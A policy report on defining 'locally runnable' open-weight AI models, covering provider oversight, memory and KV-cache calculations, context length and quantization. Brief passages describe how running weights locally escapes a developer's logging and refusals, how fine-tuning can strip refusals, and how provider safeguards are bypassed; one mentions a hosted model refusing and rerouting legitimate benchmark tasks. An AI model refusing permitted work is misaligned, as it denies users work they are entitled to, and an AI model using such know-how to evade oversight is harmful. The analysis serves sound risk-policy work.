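# What should count as a locally runnable AI model in risk policy

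## Why policy asks whether a model can run locally

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large file of numbers and a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. Most users never have the file. They type into an app, which sends their words to servers run by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and receives an answer. A model that people can reach only through a provider's servers is a hosted model. Other developers publish the file, so anyone can download it and try to run the model on other computers. Such a model is open-weight, whatever its licence or size.

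An open-weight model runs locally when it runs on hardware the user controls, with no intermediary. Regulators care whether people can run a model this way because a provider could otherwise monitor or stop its use. Risk assessments, export rules and release decisions often depend on whether people can run a model locally, but seldom state what memory, speed or budget they assume.

### What a provider can do

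Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, where the provider can act on it. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, a literature review in the journal *AI*, describes companies that log prompts and responses, refuse requests on safety grounds, impose terms of use, restrict access and discontinue services. A footnote in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the Chinese developer's own description of its open-weight model, happens to record such controls at work on American rivals. Moonshot put several models through 80 of its own coding tasks, some of them about cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and on 13 occasions fell back, apparently to a weaker model, while ten tasks tripped a "cyber guard" on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can teach a model to refuse wherever it runs, but a fallback needs a server to reroute the request. (The people asking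 were running a benchmark, so these controls also get in the way of legitimate work.)

A provider can also turn customers away. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. On July 27 it published the weights, so people with enough hardware could run the model without a subscription.

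Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the two open-weight models (train them further on material the attackers choose) to get past their refusals. OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Meta is in the same position. Its *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the download page for another open-weight model, strongly recommends adding further guardrails, but a user at home can leave them out.

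It is harder to say how much protection is lost when a model runs locally. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, from the expert group chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers layering safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. Local use removes the developer's deployment and monitoring safeguards and lets the user tamper with the effects of training. Safeguards also fail when a provider runs the model. In tests the update cites, sophisticated attackers got past them around half the time when they had ten attempts. But a provider that fails to block an attack may still have a log of it and be able to close the attacker's account. IISD, a research institute that summarised the 2026 edition, says the report found that misuse of open-weight models is harder both to prevent and to trace. Better training might help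 prevent misuse, but it would not make misuse easier to trace.

### Terms and three example models

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts to make its output useful. Models process and generate text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The context length is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can process at once. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16, which reduces the memory needed but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

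A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters every time. A mixture-of-experts model therefore has two sizes, its total parameters and its active parameters, which are those used for any one token. *Downloadable Doesn't Mean Deployable* (Langer, 2026), an article for IT managers, warns that the distinction confuses hardware buyers, because the active parameters determine the computation per token but memory has to hold the total.

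This report uses three open-weight models as examples. The smallest is gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active, and OpenAI quantized the experts to 4.25 bits per parameter before release. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) presents it as a model for devices with just 16 GB of memory.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a dense model of 29.6 billion parameters, in August 2026. According to the trade outlet Verdict, Meta says a model of this size needs over 55 GB at full precision. Meta also publishes two quantized versions, one for machines with 24 GB of video memory (the memory on a graphics card) and one for 32 GB. For the 24 GB version, Notebookcheck's *Meta Muse Glimmer runs offline on one GPU* lists an Nvidia RTX 4090 or 5090 graphics card, or an Apple Mac with the M4 Max chip.

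Kimi K3 is about a hundred times larger. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and it uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights, which makes the published file compact for a model of its size, but the software developer Simon Willison still recorded it at 1.56 terabytes on release day (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends running the model on linked systems of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used in AI data centres.

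| | gpt-oss-20b | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 20.9 billion | 29.6 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 3.6 billion | all (dense) | 104 billion |
| Context length, in tokens | 131,072 | 131,072 or more | 1,048,576 |
| Size of the weights | 13.7 GB | over 55 GB in full; 16.8 or 19.7 GB quantized | 1.56 TB |
| Developer's hardware guidance | 16 GB of memory | 24 or 32 GB of video memory quantized, 64 GB in full | 64 or more accelerators |

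### Three meanings of "local"

Writers on the subject use "local" for three arrangements: a model on the device in front of the user, on servers the user owns, or on servers the user rents.

Sokhansanj uses "local AI" to mean models that run on personal computers, laptops and eventually smartphones, without a constant internet connection. He contrasts it with open models in data centres, which are easier to oversee because of the investment and physical presence they require. He argues that AI policy has mostly assumed, often implicitly, that models run in data centres, and that several techniques are undermining this assumption. Quantization and mixture-of-experts designs let larger models run on smaller machines. Distillation trains a small model on a large one's output, giving it some of the larger model's ability. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early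 2025. The original needs several servers, but the company Unsloth made quantized versions that ran on high-end consumer machines with performance he calls at least qualitatively comparable. He makes a persuasive case that more capable models are becoming able to run locally, but his definition is loose because it names kinds of device without setting a figure for memory, speed or price.

When a model runs on the user's own device, no one else logs or filters the prompts, and the provider has no account to close. Sokhansanj writes that outsiders could not monitor such a system "without hacking into local systems". James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that users of an open-weight model might not know whether it will "phone home" with their data, but disconnecting the machine from the network prevents this.

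When a model runs on servers that a company or university owns, the developer has just as little control over its use. The operation is easier to notice, though, because racks of accelerators require a purchase order, a building and a lot of electricity. The institution can also oversee its staff by logging what they ask and locking them out, but this does little good if the institution itself is misusing the model.

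Running a model on rented servers involves another company. Hyperstack, which rents out AI chips, describes running Kimi K3 on its machines for $64 an hour. Moonshot, the model's developer, has no part in this arrangement, so it cannot see how the model is used, refuse requests or withdraw access. The rental company knows who is paying and can close the account or switch off the machine, but it does not ordinarily screen each prompt as the provider of a hosted model can. How much of the work it can see depends on the contract and the technical set-up.

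Renting a machine also differs from paying a company to run an open-weight model. OpenAI arranged for Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's AWS and about a dozen other platforms to support gpt-oss at launch. Where such a platform runs the model itself, it can log and refuse customers' requests, as OpenAI can with the models it serves.

These usages conflict even within a single article. Langer calculates that a model of 2.4 trillion parameters needs at least nine of Nvidia's 141 GB H200 chips to hold its weights, and says "locally" then means in one's own data centre or on a rented cluster. Yet his table of hardware classes lists models of that size as "Non-Local".

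### Four claims that run together

The statement "Anyone can download it and run it at home" makes three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the model's weights are available, some machine can run them, and an ordinary person's machine can run them. A warning about misuse usually adds a fourth claim that also needs its own evidence, which is that the model can do the harmful thing in question when running on that person's machine.

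All three example models can be downloaded. This is the easiest claim to check, and legal rules on open weights tend to start from it.

Published sources differ on how much hardware Kimi K3 needs. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators. A user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes a successful installation on two servers with eight chips each. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set-up guide from a widely used inference project, also gives a two-server H200 configuration and marks that chip as verified. Moonshot's figure is for serving many users efficiently, so an assessor who took it for a minimum would overstate the number of chips needed by a factor of four.

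An ordinary person's machine can't run Kimi K3 but can probably run gpt-oss-20b, since 16 GB is a common amount of memory in a new laptop. Muse Glimmer falls between them. Meta calls its target "consumer hardware", and consumers can buy an RTX 4090, but it was the top gaming card of its generation and most households own nothing like it. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) ran an 18.16 GB version without trouble on his own computer, which has 128 GB of memory, and judged that a 32 GB machine would have plenty of room left for other programs. Reports that a model "runs on a laptop" often come from people with laptops like his, so they are good evidence that the software works but weak evidence that most people could run it.

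Whether a local model is capable enough to cause harm depends on the type of harm. Local models have been able to write convincing fake news articles for years. Sokhansanj cites a study in which models from around 2023, including Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2, wrote election disinformation that readers could not tell from human writing in over half of instances. Phi-2 is small enough to run on almost any current computer.

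For biological weapons, however, developers' tests suggest less risk. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger counterpart of the 20b model, as an attacker might, and concluded that even then it did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical or for cyber risk. Meta rated Muse Glimmer "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risk after testing it, and inferred the same rating for cyber risk because a stronger Meta model had already received it. Both companies were assessing their own releases, though OpenAI brought in outside reviewers.

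Meta argues that releasing Muse Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats, partly because it scores below larger open-weight models. On VCT, a test of troubleshooting in virology, it scores 37 percent and Kimi K3 scores 48. That comparison is relevant to an attacker who has a cluster or can afford to rent one, but much less so to someone limited to a single graphics card, who cannot run Kimi K3. That person's alternatives are models of similar size, and Meta compares Muse Glimmer with two of them, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Muse Glimmer is roughly level with them overall and scores higher than both on two of the six chemical and biological tests. The gap is small, and Meta's conclusion may well still hold for this attacker, but the argument for it has to rest on the comparison with similar-sized models.

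### Two ways to get the definition wrong

A definition of "locally runnable" can create a loophole by wrongly excluding a dangerous model. It can also create a false alarm by wrongly counting a model as runnable, or as dangerous when run locally. Muse Glimmer's full-precision weights, for example, take up over 55 GB, so a rule that compared them with the memory of a 24 GB graphics card would exclude the model, even though Meta publishes a version made for that card. Going by Meta's ratings, this mistake would have little effect, but the same rule would also exclude a more dangerous model of the same size.

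The two errors cause different harms. A loophole may be permanent, because open-weight models "cannot be contained" after release, according to *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG. A false alarm harms people with good reasons to avoid a provider. Sokhansanj's examples include researchers who used local models to strip patients' identities from radiology reports, and lawyers whose clients' confidential information could end up in a cloud company's logs. Nobody has a good measure of either harm. Sokhansanj concedes that misuse of local models is hard to trace and that the case for worrying about it relies largely on extrapolation from AI in general.

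Whether a rule covers too many models or too few also depends on whose use of them it is meant to address. A rule that covers every downloadable model is too broad if the concern is a lone person with a home computer, who can't run Kimi K3. If the concern is anyone who can escape the developer's oversight, a rule limited to models that run on consumer hardware is too narrow, because a company or a well-funded criminal group can run Kimi K3 on two rented servers.

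## Memory: whether the weights and the working text fit

To run at full speed on a graphics card, a model needs everything it uses for each token to be in the card's own memory. The weights take up most of that memory, but they are not the only thing in it. The usual estimate is a sum of three amounts:

memory needed = weights + KV cache + overhead

Running a model takes memory for its weights, its KV cache and overhead, which is the memory used by the software that runs the model. The size of the weights depends on the number of parameters and how many bits store each one. The KV cache is the working memory a model keeps for the tokens already in its context, so it grows as the text gets longer. Whether a model fits on a machine therefore also depends on the context length chosen.

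### Epoch AI's limits for gaming cards

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, did this calculation in a 2025 analysis, *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*. The analysis compares the best models for a single gaming card with the best models anywhere, so Epoch AI had to work out the largest model such a card can hold. It did this for two Nvidia cards, the RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory and the RTX 5090 with 32 GB, and considered only models whose full set of weights fits on the card.

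Epoch begins by converting units. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, while software often reports memory in gibibytes (GiB), which are about 7 percent larger. By Epoch's conversion, the RTX 4090 has about 22.37 GiB and the RTX 5090 about 29.80 GiB. It then fills in the three terms:

- **Weights:** 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of models quantized to 4 bits (at some cost in quality).
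- **KV cache:** 6.6 GiB. Epoch assumes a context of about 8,000 tokens, one byte for each stored number, and a model with the depth and width of Llama, Meta's older family of open-weight models.
- **Overhead:** about 2 GiB, for Nvidia's own software, memory lost to fragmentation and other needs.

On the RTX 4090, the cache and overhead together take 8.6 GiB, which leaves a little under 14 GiB for weights. At 0.54 bytes each, 27 billion parameters take 13.6 GiB, so Epoch puts the limit at about 27 billion. The same subtraction leaves 21.2 GiB on the RTX 5090, enough for about 42 billion parameters, and Epoch gives the limit as roughly 40 billion.

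The unit conversion probably makes both limits slightly too low. Memory chips come in binary sizes, so a card sold as 24 GB has about 24 GiB, and the extra memory would hold another three billion parameters. The calculations below keep Epoch's conversion so the results can be compared with its limits.

Muse Glimmer is a bigger problem. At 29.6 billion parameters, it is over Epoch's limit for a 24 GB card, yet Meta publishes a 16.8 GB version for cards of that size. On an RTX 4090, those weights and 2 GiB of overhead would leave 4.7 GiB, which is less than the 6.6 GiB Epoch assumes for the cache. Either Meta's guidance is wrong or Epoch's assumption is too high for a model like this one.

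### Where the KV cache comes from

A language model is a stack of layers. Most layers include a step called attention, in which the model uses information from earlier tokens to process the current one. For every token, an attention layer computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. The key is used to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information that attention passes to them. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

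Each layer keeps several sets of keys and values side by side, called KV heads. The size of the cache is therefore:

KV cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because every token has both a key and a value, and the head size is how many numbers each contains.

Qwen3-32B, a dense model of 32.8 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient test. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 64 layers and 8 KV heads. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a study of what happens when software edits a KV cache, gives the head size as 128. The cache therefore holds 131,072 numbers per token (2 × 64 × 8 × 128). If each number takes one byte, as Epoch assumes, 8,192 tokens take exactly 1 GiB. Epoch allowed 6.6 times as much memory for nearly the same length of text.

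Epoch gives no layer or head counts for its figure, but if it assumed an older design, that would explain most of the gap. Attention also uses a third kind of list, the query, and in early models every query head had its own KV head. In Qwen3-32B, 64 query heads share 8 KV heads, which is called grouped-query attention. Without sharing, its cache would be eight times as large, at 8 GiB for 8,192 tokens, which is near Epoch's figure.

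Sharing is now normal. Of the 19 open-weight models whose designs are compared in *Positions Are Not Facts*, 17 use grouped-query attention. One that does not, OLMo-2-7B, stores 262,144 numbers per token, four times as many as Mistral-7B, which has the same number of layers and head size. At one byte per number, OLMo-2-7B would still need only 2 GiB for 8,192 tokens, and Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights are far too large for either gaming card, would need 1.25 GiB.

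Reserving 1 GiB for the working text instead of 6.6 GiB raises the limit from about 40 billion parameters to about 53 billion on the RTX 5090, and from 27 billion to about 39 billion on the RTX 4090. If a regulator worried about short questions adopted Epoch's limits, the rule would miss every model between the old limit and the new one.

A regulator also cannot estimate the cache from a model's size. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models in the comparison, stores 57,344 numbers per token, twice as many as Qwen2.5-7B, which has more than twelve times the parameters. For open-weight models, the layer and head counts that affect the cache's size are easy to find, because the configuration file users need to run a model normally lists them.

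### How the limit moves with context length

The number of tokens has a much larger effect than any of these design details. The table below recalculates Epoch's limits for longer contexts, keeping its 0.54 bytes per parameter and 2 GiB of overhead. For simplicity, it uses Qwen3-32B's cache per token for every model size, though real models of 9 billion or 53 billion parameters would each have their own figure.

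| Context, in tokens | KV cache | Largest model on an RTX 4090 | Largest model on an RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000, with Epoch AI's cache | 6.6 GiB | 27 billion parameters | 40 billion parameters |
| 8,192 | 1 GiB | 39 billion | 53 billion |
| 32,768 | 4 GiB | 33 billion | 47 billion |
| 65,536 | 8 GiB | 25 billion | 39 billion |
| 131,072 | 16 GiB | 9 billion | 23 billion |

Going from the shortest context to the longest cuts the limit by more than half on the RTX 5090 and by more than three quarters on the RTX 4090. The limit falls by a larger share on the RTX 4090 because the cache takes the same number of gibibytes from a smaller total.

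With a cache like Qwen3-32B's, Epoch's limit of 40 billion parameters for the RTX 5090 is about right at some 63,000 tokens of context, a length Epoch did not choose. Epoch cautions that its estimates are on the high side for long contexts. It notes that the reasoning models of the time, which write out long chains of working before they answer, could average 20,000 tokens of output, and it estimates that the cache for that much text takes 15 GiB. Qwen3-32B's design needs only 2.4 GiB. Epoch's caution is correct in principle, but with this design it starts to apply at around three times that length.

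Whether Qwen3-32B passes the test depends on the context length required. Qwen's download page lists 65.5 GB of files for the unquantized model, about twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Quantized to 0.54 bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 16.5 GiB. An RTX 4090 then has room for a cache of about 32,000 tokens, or 24,000 words, and an RTX 5090 for about 93,000 tokens. Neither card can hold the full 128K context (131,072 tokens) that the Qwen Team lists. A definition that required the full advertised context would therefore treat Qwen3-32B as not runnable on either card, although both could answer ordinary questions with it.

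Using the advertised maximum would also let a developer take a model outside the definition by advertising a longer context. For Qwen3-32B, the maximum depends partly on settings. The Qwen Team trained the model on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, then used two techniques that extend this limit fourfold during inference.

All these figures assume one byte per stored number. Many programs use two bytes by default, which doubles the size of the cache. At 131,072 tokens, the cache would then take 32 GiB, more than the total memory of an RTX 5090.

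### How much context people use

A threshold for context length has to be based on the use that a rule is meant to address. Someone who asks a model a single question might send it a few hundred words. At Qwen3-32B's rate, 750 tokens take less than a tenth of a gibibyte, so the weights account for nearly all the memory needed. An agent uses more context. It is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file reader or a command line, and the results of each step stay in its context for the next.

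The largest body of evidence comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 761 million model calls that Copilot's agent made in the first week of June 2026. The median call had a prompt of 68,000 tokens and an output of 247. The paper cites earlier studies of mostly non-agent calls, in which the median prompt was 750 tokens for text and 1,050 for text with images. On average, 48 percent of a Copilot prompt was conversation history, and another 28 percent came from the agent's use of tools. The agent's own earlier work therefore fills most of the context, so a user can't shrink it much by writing shorter instructions.

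*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found longer contexts in 4,265 sessions from 43 developers using two other coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. At the median step, the model reused 126,000 tokens of earlier context in Claude Code and 116,000 in Codex. At the 99th percentile, the figures were 918,000 and 231,000. The developers recorded their own daily work, much of it on building computer systems, so they may well be heavier users than most.

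With Qwen3-32B's cache, Copilot's median prompt would take 8.3 GiB and limit an RTX 5090 to a model of about 39 billion parameters. The median step in Claude Code would take 15.4 GiB and lower the limit to about 25 billion. The 99th percentile in Codex would fill the card before any weights were loaded. A test based on medians is also lenient, because an agent must complete the longest step of its task as well as the typical one.

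*Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) similarly finds that context made up at least 98 percent of the tokens processed in each of four sets of records from working AI services. For coding, the models processed 357 tokens of context for every token they wrote. Engineers have started to design their tests around long contexts. *Bridging LLM Serving and CXL-SSDs with Chunk-Aware KV Cache Management* (2026) tests a new kind of storage for the cache by simulating coding agents whose context grows from 128,000 to 160,000 tokens. The 131,072 tokens in the last row of the table are therefore a realistic, though demanding, case for an agent.

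This evidence is limited as a basis for setting a threshold because it records how much context people used, which may be more than they needed. Copilot, Claude Code and Codex mostly call hosted models, so the provider supplies the memory, and an agent has little reason to save context until it nears the model's limit. That limit seems to affect how much context is used. Context in Codex levels off near 231,000 tokens, while in Claude Code, which offers a longer context, it continues to 918,000. Someone with one graphics card would have to use less context, and might still get much of the same work done.

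The evidence is also about programming. Searching a large codebase for security flaws is probably similar, since it also involves reading files and running commands. Advice on a laboratory procedure may need only a short conversation, and a fake news article needs even less. A rule with a single context length would therefore be wrong for some of these harms. A threshold of 131,072 tokens would miss a 40-billion-parameter model that could give dangerous answers to short questions on an RTX 5090. If the threshold were 8,192 tokens, the rule would count that model as able to work through a codebase on the same card, though it would need some way of saving memory to do so.

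A person working alone can usually budget for one cache. An agent that hands out subtasks to several copies of the model needs more, because each copy needs its own cache for any text it doesn't share with the others. Liu and colleagues found some overlap between calls in 63 percent of Copilot's turns (a turn is everything the agent does in response to one user message), but the median number of calls running at once was only 1.15.

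### Methods that shrink the cache

Recent designs shrink the cache by much more than grouped-query attention did. *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of model architectures, describes two approaches. In OLMo3, three out of four layers look back only 4,096 tokens, so they can discard the keys and values of anything earlier. At 131,072 tokens, this cuts the cache to about 27 percent of what it would be if every layer kept everything. Qwen3.5 uses ordinary attention in only one layer out of four. The other three use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a summary of fixed size however long the text becomes.

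The effect on the fit test is large. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion total parameters, follows the same pattern as Qwen3.5. A copy of its model card from FriendliAI, a model-hosting company, lists 40 layers, of which 10 use ordinary attention with 2 KV heads each. If the head size is 256, as *ArchSpace* gives for Qwen3.5, each token adds 10,240 numbers to the cache, less than a twelfth of what Qwen3-32B stores. A context of 131,072 tokens then takes 1.25 GiB. Adding 17.6 GiB of weights and 2 GiB of overhead gives just under 21 GiB, which fits on an RTX 4090. Qwen3-32B, though slightly smaller, needs more than 34 GiB at the same context length and doesn't fit even on an RTX 5090.

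This makes any fixed parameter limit for long contexts unreliable. The table's limit of 9 billion parameters for an RTX 4090 follows from its assumptions, but a model almost four times that size can fit on the card with a long context.

The amount of text that fits on a card alongside the same weights can also depend on which program the user installs. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, another model in the comparison of 19, has a design that allows keys and values to be stored in compressed form. *Positions Are Not Facts* counts 138,240 numbers per token for it in one common program, and notes that specialised software can keep the compressed version instead.

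Agents can also shorten their own context by dropping or summarising older messages when a session approaches the model's limit, a step called compaction. Copilot did this in 7.8 percent of sessions, and each time it removed over 70 percent of the tokens in the prompt. In *TraceLab*, 18.4 percent of Codex sessions included at least one compaction, compared with 4.5 percent for Claude Code, as expected from Codex's shorter limit. A home user with room for 32,000 tokens could run an agent in the same way, but it would have to compact far more often. The agent would lose details each time and have to read some files again. It is hard to say how much worse it would do its job, since token counts don't measure whether a task succeeded.

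Some programs try to keep only the parts of the cache that matter for the current question. *Positions Are Not Facts* tests one of these methods, FINCH, on questions about where objects are in texts of about 32,000 tokens. With the cache limited to 512 tokens, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 46 to 43 percent on one set of 100 questions and from 40 to 33 percent on a harder set. Another method, Quest, scored only 22 and 12 percent with the same limit. FINCH's loss is small for such a large reduction, but the method needs the question before it can select what to keep, and an agent often can't know which file it will need ten steps later.

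An assessor should therefore treat the simple formula as giving the memory a model needs when the user takes no steps to reduce it. The formula may slightly overstate the requirement for older designs. For recent ones, the result will be several times too high unless the assessor counts only the layers that keep a full cache.

### Why every expert needs room

The weights term has to count a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters because the model keeps switching experts. In each layer, a small component called a router chooses experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 for each token. Nobody can know in advance which experts the model will use for a given text, and it is likely to use most of them over a few paragraphs. The card must hold all of them to avoid fetching weights from somewhere slower while the model is running.

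Using active parameters instead would wrongly count some very large models as locally runnable. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. At 0.54 bytes each, the active ones would take 11 GiB, so the model would appear to run comfortably on an RTX 4090. But all its parameters together take 118 GiB. Even four RTX 5090s, with about 119 GiB between them, would have almost no room left for the cache and overhead.

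The name "A3B" can lead to the same mistake at a smaller scale. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 3.3 billion active parameters, which would fit on a phone, but its weights take over 15 GiB when quantized. Its cache is small, at 49,152 numbers per token, so with 131,072 tokens the model needs about 23.4 GiB in all. That fits on an RTX 5090 but narrowly fails to fit on an RTX 4090.

A test based on total parameters favours dense models, a bias Epoch acknowledges. A mixture-of-experts model usually performs better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, but worse than a dense model with the same total, so a dense model makes better use of a card that must hold every parameter. In an April 2025 example from Epoch's data, the dense Qwen3-32B scored 66.8 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 62 percent. A list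 limited to models that fit on a card will also understate what people can do with mixture-of-experts models by keeping part of the model elsewhere.

### Ordinary memory and disk

The computer that houses a graphics card has its own memory, which is usually larger and much cheaper than the card's. In offloading, software keeps some of a model's weights in that memory and either copies them to the card when needed or has the main processor do that part of the calculation. Epoch mentions offloading as a way to exceed its limits but doesn't include it when calculating them, because it tends to make the model much slower.

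Once offloading counts, whether a model fits depends on the computer's ordinary memory as well as the card's. A computer with an RTX 5090 and 128 GB of ordinary memory has ample room for the 118 GiB of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model about six times larger than Epoch's limit. Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement because the constantly used parts can stay on the card while the experts, only a few of which are active at a time, sit in ordinary memory. A dense model of the same size would have to use every offloaded parameter for every token.

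Some computers have no separate video memory. In Apple's recent Macs, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory. A rule based on video memory would need to specify how much of that pool counts.

A shared memory pool can be tight even for gpt-oss-20b, the smallest of the example models. Its weights take 12.8 GiB. With Epoch's 2 GiB of overhead, the 16 GB device OpenAI has in mind has a little over 1 GiB left for the KV cache, the operating system and any other programs. OpenAI's guidance is fair for short conversations on a machine running little else, but a laptop with a browser open might have to move part of the model to disk.

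If disk storage counted as memory, almost every open-weight model would pass the memory test. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights, for example, fit on a 2-terabyte solid-state drive, which is common in home computers. Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 accelerators, but software that read each expert from the drive as needed could in principle produce text from it. In practice, the long wait for each token rules out such a set-up.

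Companies that serve agents already spread the KV cache over several kinds of storage. *DualPath* (2026) reports that an agent's context can reach a million tokens and that a server's memory holds only a small part of all the caches, so operators keep the rest on solid-state drives. In the test system in *Coda* (2026), each 80 GB accelerator has about 34 GiB available for the cache, backed by 384 GiB of ordinary memory and 2 TiB of solid-state storage. This works because agents spend much of their time waiting for a tool to finish or a person to reply, and a waiting agent's cache can stay in slower storage until the work resumes.

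A home user can do the same by saving a long session's cache to disk overnight, so the model doesn't have to read everything again in the morning. This helps less with extending a single session, because ordinary attention layers use the whole cache for every token the model writes, and keeping any part of it off the card slows each token down. Extra storage lets a person save more sessions for later, but the card's memory still largely determines how much text the model can work with at full speed.

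The wording of a memory test therefore affects which models count as locally runnable. Qwen3-235B-A22B fails the test "fits in 32 GB of video memory" but passes "runs on a computer with a 32 GB graphics card" if the computer has enough ordinary memory and the user accepts slow output.

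## Precision: how far a model can be compressed and still count as the same model

The memory limits calculated above assume about 4 bits per parameter. Developers usually train models at 16 bits, and someone with a small graphics card can compress them to 2. Each reduction alters the parameters, so the copy on a home computer often differs slightly from the model its developer tested. A definition of "locally runnable" has to state how much worse the copy can be and still count as the same model.

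### How rounding makes a model smaller

Quantization replaces each parameter with the nearest value on a short list. The list has 256 values at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits and only four at 2 bits. In the simplest method, the software divides the parameters into blocks, finds the smallest and largest value in each block, and spaces the list evenly between them. With b bits per parameter:

step = (largest − smallest) / (2^b − 1)

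For example, a block of four parameters might have the values −0.30, −0.11, 0.04 and 0.45. They span 0.75, so the step is 0.05 at 4 bits (0.75 / 15) and 0.25 at 2 bits (0.75 / 3).

| Original | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.300 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| −0.11 | −0.109 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At 4 bits, no parameter moves by more than 0.01. At 2 bits, 0.04 turns negative and becomes the same number as −0.11.

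Real blocks are larger, often 32 or 64 parameters, and the file also has to store each block's step and starting point, so a "4-bit" file uses more than 4 bits per parameter. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, counts 4.5 bits per parameter for a 4-bit format with blocks of 64, and 5 bits with blocks of 32. The table gives sizes for a model of 30 billion parameters. Its third column uses average bit counts for files made with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on home computers, as reported by Kaya and by Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*.

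| Precision | Size at exactly that many bits | Size of a typical file | Gaming card needed, with a short context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 60 GB | 60 GB | more than 32 GB |
| 8 bits | 30 GB | 32 GB | slightly more than 32 GB |
| 4 bits | 15 GB | 18 GB | 24 GB |
| 2 bits | 7.5 GB | 11 GB | 16 GB |

### Why some parameters need more bits

Evenly spaced lists work badly when a block contains one unusually large value. If the largest parameter in the example were 4.50 instead of 0.45, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.32, and −0.11 and 0.04 would both become 0.02. Smaller blocks limit how many parameters an outlier affects. Some methods store outliers separately at higher precision, and others use sample text to adjust the parameters so that their errors partly cancel out.

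Errors also matter more in some parts of a model than in others. Zhao and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom used this to compress DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models. Earlier research had found that a few very influential weights are concentrated in the matrices that produce the output of each layer's feed-forward step (the part that contains the experts in a mixture-of-experts model). The team used 6 bits for these matrices in the first two expert layers, 4 bits in every fourth layer after that, and 3 bits in the rest.

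The result averaged 3.59 bits per parameter, compared with 3.81 for llama.cpp's standard 3-bit format, and it lowered DeepSeek-R1's average score by 0.34 percent instead of 1.80 percent. Giving more bits to the sensitive matrices preserved performance better than spreading the same bits evenly. A rule that specified only "3-bit" would treat the two files as equivalent.

### Small losses on ordinary tests

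*"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of 8-bit and 4-bit formats, with over 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, the 8-bit copies kept 99.75 percent of the original score on average and the 4-bit copies kept 99.36 percent. On a harder set of tests, the smallest model kept 96.1 percent of its score at 4 bits and the largest kept 98.9 percent.

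Later results are similar. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), which collects published scores for mid-size models, finds that 8-bit versions stay within 0.77 points of the original on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The 4-bit versions lose between 0.43 and 1.43 points on MMLU and up to about 4 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

These figures are for carefully compressed copies. *Towards Green AI* (2026) compared widely available compression methods and found that most of the 4-bit methods caused substantial drops on more than half the tasks, while most 8-bit results stayed within 2.5 percent of the original.

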